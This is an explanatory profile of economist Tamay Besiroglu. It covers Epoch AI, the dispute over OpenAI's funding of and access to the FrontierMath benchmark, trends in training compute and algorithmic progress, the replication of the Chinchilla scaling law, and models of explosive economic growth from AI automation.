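# Tamay Besiroglu on compute trends, explosive growth and automating all labor

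## Besiroglu's career and the FrontierMath funding dispute

Tamay Besiroglu is an economist by training who studies how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) improves and how it could affect economic growth. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that measures and forecasts AI progress. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His research, most of it co-authored, covers the history of the computing power used in AI and the economics of automation.

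People with very different expectations about AI read this work. In October 2025 Besiroglu gave a seminar on their disagreement. According to the abstract on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tamay Besiroglu* (2025), economists expect growth of around 2% a year more or less indefinitely, while many top AI researchers expect Dyson spheres soon (hypothetical structures that would surround a star and capture its energy). The talk covered why economists are skeptical and what evidence might change their minds. Besiroglu has worked on both Epoch's records of how much computation each model took and economic models of how better software leads to faster growth. Economists who think the AI researchers are wrong can still use the records, and AI researchers who expect a transformed economy still need an economic model to support that forecast.

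### From forecasting to Google DeepMind

After studying economics, Besiroglu worked at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, and then at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. The group's director, Neil Thompson, became an adviser to Epoch. *Announcing Epoch*, the institute's founding statement, lists seven founders: Jaime Sevilla, Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They set out to clarify when and how developers would build "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on society as large as the industrial revolution's. They later studied the bottlenecks that could stop developers from building ever larger models, the supply of training data, and the formulas that relate a model's size to its performance.

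Besiroglu was Epoch's associate director until he left to co-lead Mechanize. He stayed on as a research advisor, according to the biography Epoch attaches to *FrontierMath* (2024), by Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson. In August 2026 Google was negotiating a proposed $1.5 billion deal for Mechanize's technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). In September the Chinese technology site IT之家, citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the hiring deal and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026)).

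### Compute and algorithmic progress

Epoch's measurements rely on two concepts, parameters and training compute. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a standard language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. When a developer keeps those figures secret, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of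 peak speed the chips achieved.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If one design needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a given accuracy and a later design needs 10²², the methods have become ten times as efficient, even if chips have not improved.

Epoch treats compute as the main measurable driver of AI progress partly because anyone can estimate this single number for systems built decades apart. Compute also reflects both model size and the amount of training data, which matter separately, and performance tends to rise with it in a regular way. Algorithmic progress may matter as much, but it can't be measured from a single training run. Researchers infer it by comparing models that perform equally well and estimating how much less compute the newer one needed. The emphasis on compute therefore reflects what outsiders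 can observe as well as what causes progress, and a large compute figure does not by itself show that compute caused an improvement.

Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts on global problems, republishes Epoch's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists joint reports on the cost of AI development, with the AI Index (Stanford's annual survey of the field), and on the energy demand of AI training, with EPRI (an electric power research institute). Epoch has also advised the British government and the EU's AI Office. Most of its money comes from donors, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose listed grants since June 2022 come to about $48 million. Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose products it measures. One of those contracts led to its most damaging controversy.

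### What FrontierMath tests

In November 2024 Besiroglu, Elliot Glazer and Caroline Falkman Olsson announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI models on advanced mathematics. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on older tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. More than 60 mathematicians helped produce hundreds of new problems, each of which would typically take a specialist hours or days. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

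Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a large whole number, that a program can check. Reviewers looked for problems whose answers a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, and although the models could write and run code as they worked, none solved more than 2% of the problems.

If FrontierMath's problems and answers get into a model's training data, the model may reproduce solutions it could not have worked out. Epoch therefore kept most of the problems unpublished, and outsiders took that to mean that no AI company had them.

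### Who knew about OpenAI, and when

OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on December 20, 2024.

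At that unveiling, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while other models scored under 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its technical paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not yet mention ownership or access.

The rest came out in January 2025, when a contractor on the project posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the web forum LessWrong under the name meemi. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked the mathematicians to sign nondisclosure agreements and to keep their problems out of email and shared online editors. According to the post, Epoch had not actively told them that OpenAI was paying, and did not contact them about this even on December 20. The contractor believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known.

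Besiroglu replied in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake and should have made openness with its contributors "a non-negotiable part" of the agreement. He said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying, and had not named the lab. The contract, he said, barred Epoch from revealing who the funder was or that OpenAI had access to much of the data.

The contract explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI to the mathematicians, but not why many of them were never told that there was a corporate sponsor. In its later clarification, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Knowing this might have led some to ask questions or decline.

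### The defense and its weak points

Besiroglu defended the benchmark itself. He wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that its employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", meaning kept apart from training. He added that AI companies benefit from having a test that their models have not trained on. Epoch could also check results independently using a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

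The last claim was wrong in two respects. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had just written on Reddit that the team was still developing the holdout set and had not yet verified the 25% score. He thought the score was legitimate but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. A few days later, Epoch clarified that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems, so "unseen" applied only to the answers. The economist Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate, called the messaging muddled and singled out this discrepancy (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). Withholding the solutions prevents the simplest form of cheating, training on the answers, but a company that has the questions can still pay people to solve them or train on similar ones.

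Some commenters on LessWrong also objected to the verbal promise and wanted it in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it and because people often train on test data without noticing. Others thought a ban on training missed most of the problem. A company that can run a hard test at will can try many small changes to its models and keep the ones that raise the score, which speeds up development even if no test problems enter the training data. These commenters argued that some contributors had probably hoped to give the public early warning of dangerous abilities and had instead helped a developer reach those abilities sooner. One participant who accepted that Epoch had erred still thought the benchmark was worthwhile, reasoning that the benefit of informing the world about AI progress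 probably outweighed any acceleration.

People outside the forum mostly criticized OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of AI companies' claims, called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview that Fortune published on January 21 (Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He wanted OpenAI to disclose its arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

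When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, far below the 25% in OpenAI's demonstration. OpenAI's access to the problems may have inflated the earlier score, but there are also innocent explanations for the gap. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing time or better supporting software, and that OpenAI had tested on 180 problems while Epoch used 290. The released model was also different from the one OpenAI had demonstrated, according to a report reproduced in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

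A cleaner comparison came later in 2025 from Tier 4, a harder extension of the benchmark that OpenAI also funded. OpenAI had 28 of its 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from the withheld set. The model therefore solved a quarter of the withheld problems and about a tenth of those OpenAI had, the opposite of what cheating would produce. The result cannot settle what happened with o3, because it rests on only eight solved problems and a later model, but it is still the best direct evidence that OpenAI's access did not drive its scores.

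### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. The benchmark's announcement now carries a conflict-of-interest statement, and the results page has a notice that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reproduces the notice beside its chart.

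The Tier 4 holdout was probably the most useful change, because it withholds both the questions and the answers from OpenAI and so does not depend on a promise. Epoch continued to work for OpenAI, and its client list includes two further OpenAI projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. The list does not give the value of any company's contract. A LessWrong commenter estimated in 2025 that the original benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to produce.

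### Errors and saturation

The audit found errors in the problems, an issue unrelated to secrecy. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. Epoch announced that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The following month it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Scores on the first version, including those at the center of the dispute, therefore come from a test in which a large share of the problems had to be corrected or removed.

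Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each condensing weeks of research into one question. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 Epoch declared the tier saturated, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported (henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that are not public. It had also solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

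Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 90.2%, and Anthropic never had OpenAI's access to the problems. A model can therefore score very high without privileged access, though that access may have helped o3.

Epoch has since moved to unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, selected 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. A model passes only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean, a computer language that checks each step. In the first tests, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other systems solved none. Epoch cannot give a sponsor the solutions to such problems in advance because none are known, although a model may still draw on published work that comes close to one.

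## What records of past AI systems show about compute and algorithms

Records of training compute stay useful for decades, whereas benchmarks such as FrontierMath can lose their value within two years. Besiroglu and his co-authors used such records to estimate how fast training compute has grown and how much of AI's improvement came from better methods rather than more compute.

### Training compute since 1952

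*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim, Besiroglu and three others, covers 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onward had had little time to gather citations, so the authors selected those by judgment.

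When a paper did not report its training compute, Besiroglu and his co-authors estimated it in one of two ways. The first method counts the operations needed to pass one training example through the network and triples that number, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many again. It then multiplies the result by the number of examples and the number of times the developer went through them. The second method estimates compute from the chips used and the training time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. The team expected most estimates to be right within a factor of two. To account for this uncertainty, they refitted the trend 1,000 times on random samples of the systems, multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two.

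Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (95% interval: 17 to 29), roughly the pace at which chips improved. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0). Besiroglu and his coauthors also saw a separate group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. Large companies trained these models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time, and the amount used doubled about every 10 months (7.7 to 17.1).

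The speed-up around 2010 is clear in the data, though the data include only 19 systems from the six decades before it. The evidence for a third era is weaker. It rests on 16 models, which the authors selected by eye before finding a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

An older estimate shows how much the choice of years matters. In 2018 OpenAI researchers calculated a doubling time of 3.4 months for training compute from 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months when they restricted their larger dataset to about the same years, so the calculation was sound, but it would have been a very poor forecast. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017, while a 3.4-month doubling time would have implied more than 500 times as much.

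The 10-month figure has also been superseded. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. The slower growth that Sevilla and colleagues found among the largest models may have been noise, as they suspected, or an effect of the chip shortage that began in 2020. The newer figure also covers only language models, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

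### The Chinchilla scaling law and its correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is about 6ND, so doubling either costs the same. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They described the results with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data:

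L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token on average. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

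For a fixed compute budget C, the best balance is the point at which a 1% increase in parameters N would lower the loss by exactly as much as the matching cut in data D would raise it. At that point, N is proportional to C^a and D is proportional to C^(1−a), where a = β/(α+β). When β is large relative to α, extra text reduces error quickly, so a growing budget should go more towards parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. Two found the best model size for each compute budget directly from the training runs and gave 0.50 and 0.49, which means that parameters and data should grow about equally. The third, fitting the formula, gave 0.46, with an oddly narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute. Chinchilla's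 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, although the fitted formula implied a ratio of about 70.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper, in which each dot represents one model. A dot's position gives the model's size and compute, and its color gives the loss. They converted the PDF into a format that stores shapes as text, read off every dot's coordinates and color code, and matched the colors against the chart's color scale. The scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. The axis for model size has no tick marks, which added some error. They excluded five outliers trained on very little text and refitted the formula to the remaining 240 runs.

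| | Original fit | Refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best increase in model size for 100× compute | 8.2× | 10.6× |
| Best increase in training data for 100× compute | 12.2× | 9.4× |

The last two rows come from raising 100 to the power a and to the power 1 − a. With the original exponents, a developer with 100 times the compute should increase data by a factor about 1.5 times as large as the factor for model size. With the corrected ones, the two should grow almost equally, as DeepMind's other two methods had indicated. For Gopher's compute budget, the original formula gives an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, while the corrected one gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind built.

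The original fit failed for two reasons. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit. The DeepMind paper printed β as 0.28, while a comment in its source files gave 0.2849. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The rest of the misfit came from the optimizer, the program that searches for the best-fitting values. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit.

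Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues measured uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random samples of their data. Each time, the optimizer stopped close to where it had started, so the estimates barely differed. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the interval should have been about 50 times wider, and that a valid interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, publicly confirmed the averaging problem after the first version of the replication appeared.

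The correction left the 20-to-1 rule intact but showed how uncertain it becomes at large scale. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refitted formula is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues also listed several studies that had relied on the faulty numbers, including Epoch's own estimate of an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

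In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later used the replication's code to test another weakness. The parameter counts in the DeepMind paper are ambiguous by up to 15%, but the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 under every interpretation. Scaling laws in general are more fragile. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to reproduce the work.

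The recipe of 20 tokens per parameter is now mostly of historical interest. It minimizes the loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

### How much came from better methods

The same formula offers a way to separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) kept the formula's form but fitted new constants to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of text such as Wikipedia articles. Ho and Besiroglu were joint first authors.

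They replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose a model from 2020 has the same number of parameters and tokens as one from 2016 but predicts text better. In the fit, four years of progress in methods account for the difference, as if the newer model were larger and had trained on more text. Multiplying effective parameters by effective tokens gives effective compute, and its growth rate measures algorithmic progress.

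By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Of about 90 versions of the model compared, the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months. Because halvings compound, the compute needed would fall about 190-fold over nine years if it halved every 14.3 months, and about 17-million-fold if it halved every 4.5 months.

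The study's most quoted number is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues obtained it by extending the trend and warned that they had not directly observed a gain even half as large. The effects of newer methods and larger budgets are also hard to separate, because the two tended to arrive together. Their analysis also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training data.

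Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. These shares come from Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each contributes.

An earlier study of image recognition found that algorithms played a larger role. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a similar model to the accuracy of systems on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months, and that algorithms explained 25% to 70% of the gains between pairs of well-known systems.

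Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that simpler measurements can mislead because the result depends heavily on the accuracy target. OpenAI researchers had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and less than one month for 88%, since older methods could hardly reach the harder target with any amount of compute.

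Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech investigated this problem further with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed recent improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the weakened model needed to match the original. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

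The missing gains seem to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extending that pattern to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and replacing an earlier scaling rule that favored bigger models over more data with Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would have been only about 20-fold.

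The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero.

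These experiments also have a serious weakness. The largest model had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 spans several orders of magnitude and is sensitive to small errors in the slope for LSTMs. Still, the estimate of 3,360 is within a factor of seven of the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues, who had warned that gains might depend on scale. The disagreement between the two papers, both co-authored by Neil Thompson, is mainly about how to interpret the number. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, growing compute budgets produced much of what looked like independent progress in methods, and slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

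### How long the growth can continue

Epoch's researchers have also studied the costs and physical limits behind these trends. The table lists current estimates where they exist and labels older results as historical.

| Question | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will human-written text run out? | Projections from the DeepMind training runs (Hoffmann and colleagues) | History (2022): a model with 10 trillion parameters would ideally need 216 trillion tokens, when most large models used about 300 billion. This measures demand for text, not the supply. |
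| How fast does GPU price-performance improve? | Spending on AI chips since 2023, adjusted for inflation (Epoch AI) | A dollar buys 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. |
| What is the longest useful training run? | Training times of frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | About nine months. Training times grow 1.4× a year and should reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). |
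| How fast do training costs rise? | Epoch's tracking of frontier models (Epoch AI) | 3.5× a year. History: rough outside estimates were $35 million for AlphaGo Zero (2017) and $4.6 million for GPT-3 (2020). |
| Can scaling continue through 2030? | Extrapolation from notable models (Epoch AI) | About 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. |
| How large is the compute gap between academia and industry? | Milestone systems up to 2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | History (2022): the large corporate models began 100 to 1,000 times above the trend for other systems. The authors did not separate out university models. |

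Training time is limited because chips and methods keep improving. A developer who waits and starts a shorter run on better hardware can eventually overtake one who started early. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

Most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. Costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which together would multiply compute by about 5.2 a year. This is close to the observed factor of 5, although Epoch measured these trends over different periods. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the combined growth.

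Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, half the rate for frontier training compute. Leading companies can outpace the market for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since others still hold most of them. Epoch AI warns that these companies' growth could slow within a few years, once their share is large, unless chip production speeds up. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes. Epoch nevertheless expects the current trends to continue through 2030.

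### Objections to extrapolating the trends

One objection is that the datasets contain only notable models. A system often becomes notable because it is large, and older, obscure systems are hard to find. Sevilla and colleagues replied that adding lesser-known papers evenly across the years would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. They thought their selection had, if anything, made recent growth look slower, because compute was then growing more slowly for the largest models than for the rest. They also checked the systems that had set new compute records and found broadly the same pattern, but only after excluding two versions of AlphaGo. With those included, growth after 2015 was noticeably slower. The reply is therefore convincing for the long-run trend but less so for periods of a few years, where one or two systems can change the result.

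Selection affects counts of models more. As the frontier moves past a compute threshold, a smaller share of the models above it are notable or publicly documented, so Epoch AI expects its projected counts to be too low.

Companies also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Random errors in these estimates do little harm. At the current pace, an estimate that is off by a factor of two shifts a model by about five months on a trend that has run for years. Secrecy does more damage if it hides the largest runs, because averaging can't correct for missing models. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible reason for the apparent slowdown they saw in 2022. Their figures also leave out the trial runs before the final one, so they understate the compute needed to develop a model.

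The most basic objection is that compute is an input, while people care about what AI can do. Scaling laws partly address this because they relate compute to loss with some regularity, but a lower loss in predicting text does not translate directly into useful skills. Epoch now tracks abilities separately, with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute. Much of the advantage of reasoning models comes from extra computation while they answer, which records of training compute do not include.

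## What economic models say about automation, growth and timelines

Besiroglu and his co-authors used growth theory to study what would happen to an economy that used AI widely. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave three reasons why AI could bring explosive growth and examined nine reasons why it might not. They counted growth as explosive if world output rose by at least 30% in a year, about ten times the recent rate. Most of the argument is conditional on AI being able to do most or all of the work people now do.

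### Three routes to explosive growth

A simple production function shows how the first argument works:

Y = A·K^0.35·L^0.65

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor and A is the level of technology. Doubling K alone multiplies output by only 1.27, because the same number of workers share the extra machines. Today's economies are roughly in this position, since companies can invest in more machines but not in a larger population. If AI can do the work of L, investment can double both K and L, which doubles output. If the larger economy also does more research and this raises A by 10%, output grows to 2.2 times its original level, while K and L have only doubled. Some of that output pays for the next round of machines, AI workers and research, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

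How much A rises depends on the idea production function, the equation that relates research inputs to the rate of technical progress:

(1/A)·(dA/dt) ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

Here I is research input, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run A grows in proportion to I^r, where r = λ/φ. Erdil and Besiroglu took an r of about 0.32 for the US economy from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research input would eventually raise A by about 25%, so the 10% in the example is modest.

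Growth accelerates whenever r + d is greater than 1, where d measures the returns to scaling up capital and labor together. In the example, d is 0.35 + 0.65 = 1, but with r at 0.32, growth would accelerate for any d above 0.68. The result therefore holds even with quite severe diminishing returns, provided that AI can replace labor.

The second argument does without new ideas. Technology stays fixed and companies build AI workers as they build machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that output then grows by more than 30% a year if

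c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI worker as productive as an average American and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They took an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and priced that much computation on 2023 chips, which gave about $15,000 per worker. A savings rate of about 20%, ordinary for a Western country, would be enough. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. At 10¹⁶ operations a second the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expected cheaper chips to close such a gap within 10 to 20 years. They did not include the cost of robots.

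The third argument is that partial automation could also be enough. Suppose people keep a fraction f of tasks and AI makes all the others almost free. People move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that shows how badly a shortage in one task holds back the rest. With f = 10% and ρ = −1, output rises 100-fold. With f = 25% and ρ = −2, it rises eightfold. These are one-time gains, so the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. At 30% a year, an eightfold rise takes about 8 years and a hundredfold rise almost 18.

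Erdil and Besiroglu trusted this argument less than the other two, partly because it assumes practically unlimited AI labor. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

### Regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation

Erdil and Besiroglu rated each of the nine objections by how likely it was to prevent explosive growth. They rated regulation "unlikely" to do so, which they defined as a probability of 10% to 33%. Governments could restrict large training runs, which need conspicuous data centers, or bar AI from hospitals and courtrooms. But better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training, so enforcement would need increasing surveillance. The economic and military gains would also tempt countries to abandon the restrictions.

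They cite England's attempt during the Industrial Revolution to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, which smugglers defeated. The comparison is loose because England wanted to keep its technology from foreigners, whereas a licensing rule for doctors or lawyers restricts the use of technology at home, and members of the profession have a reason to defend it.

Land and energy are harder to multiply than AI workers, but Erdil and Besiroglu noted that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If output could grow a hundredfold before hitting such limits, growth of 30% a year could last almost 18 years. Slow construction is a more serious problem. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks of about 15%, and explosive growth would require twice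 that peak. No large economy has built that fast, though Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI could help one do so.

The third objection is that automation will be slow because some tasks need vastly more computation than others. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu considered 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. They also pointed out that when each task limits the gains from the others, most of the gain comes from automating the last few, so even a steady pace of automation would end in a burst of growth. That argument works only if automation eventually reaches all or nearly all tasks.

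Erdil and Besiroglu found none of the nine objections decisive, but they were not confident that explosive growth would happen. They rated five of the objections "unlikely" to prevent it and four "very unlikely". If the first five were independent and each had a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that none of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the objections are correlated, which raises that chance. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very powerful, it will help overcome several bottlenecks at once.

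They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all work, and that estimates below 20% are unreasonably low. In their introduction, they also gave about even odds that both the automation and the growth will happen, a stronger claim that they did not defend separately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called the review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods.

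### Matt Clancy's objections

Besiroglu had given a higher figure three months earlier in *The Great Inflection*, a written debate with Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. They defined explosive growth more strictly, as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade. Assuming AI that could do the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

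Clancy explained past growth with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing something requires many tasks, and none can be skipped. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, which frees people to work on the others, but each remaining task also becomes 1% harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task. Clancy thought this fairly described the 20th century, when machines took over the work of dockers, assembly workers and human "computers" but growth did not visibly accelerate.

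Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed costly changes around them, while a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. Compute also expands with investment, unlike the supply of human engineers. He argued that even if AI could do only 75% of tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and he expected the increase to be at least that large.

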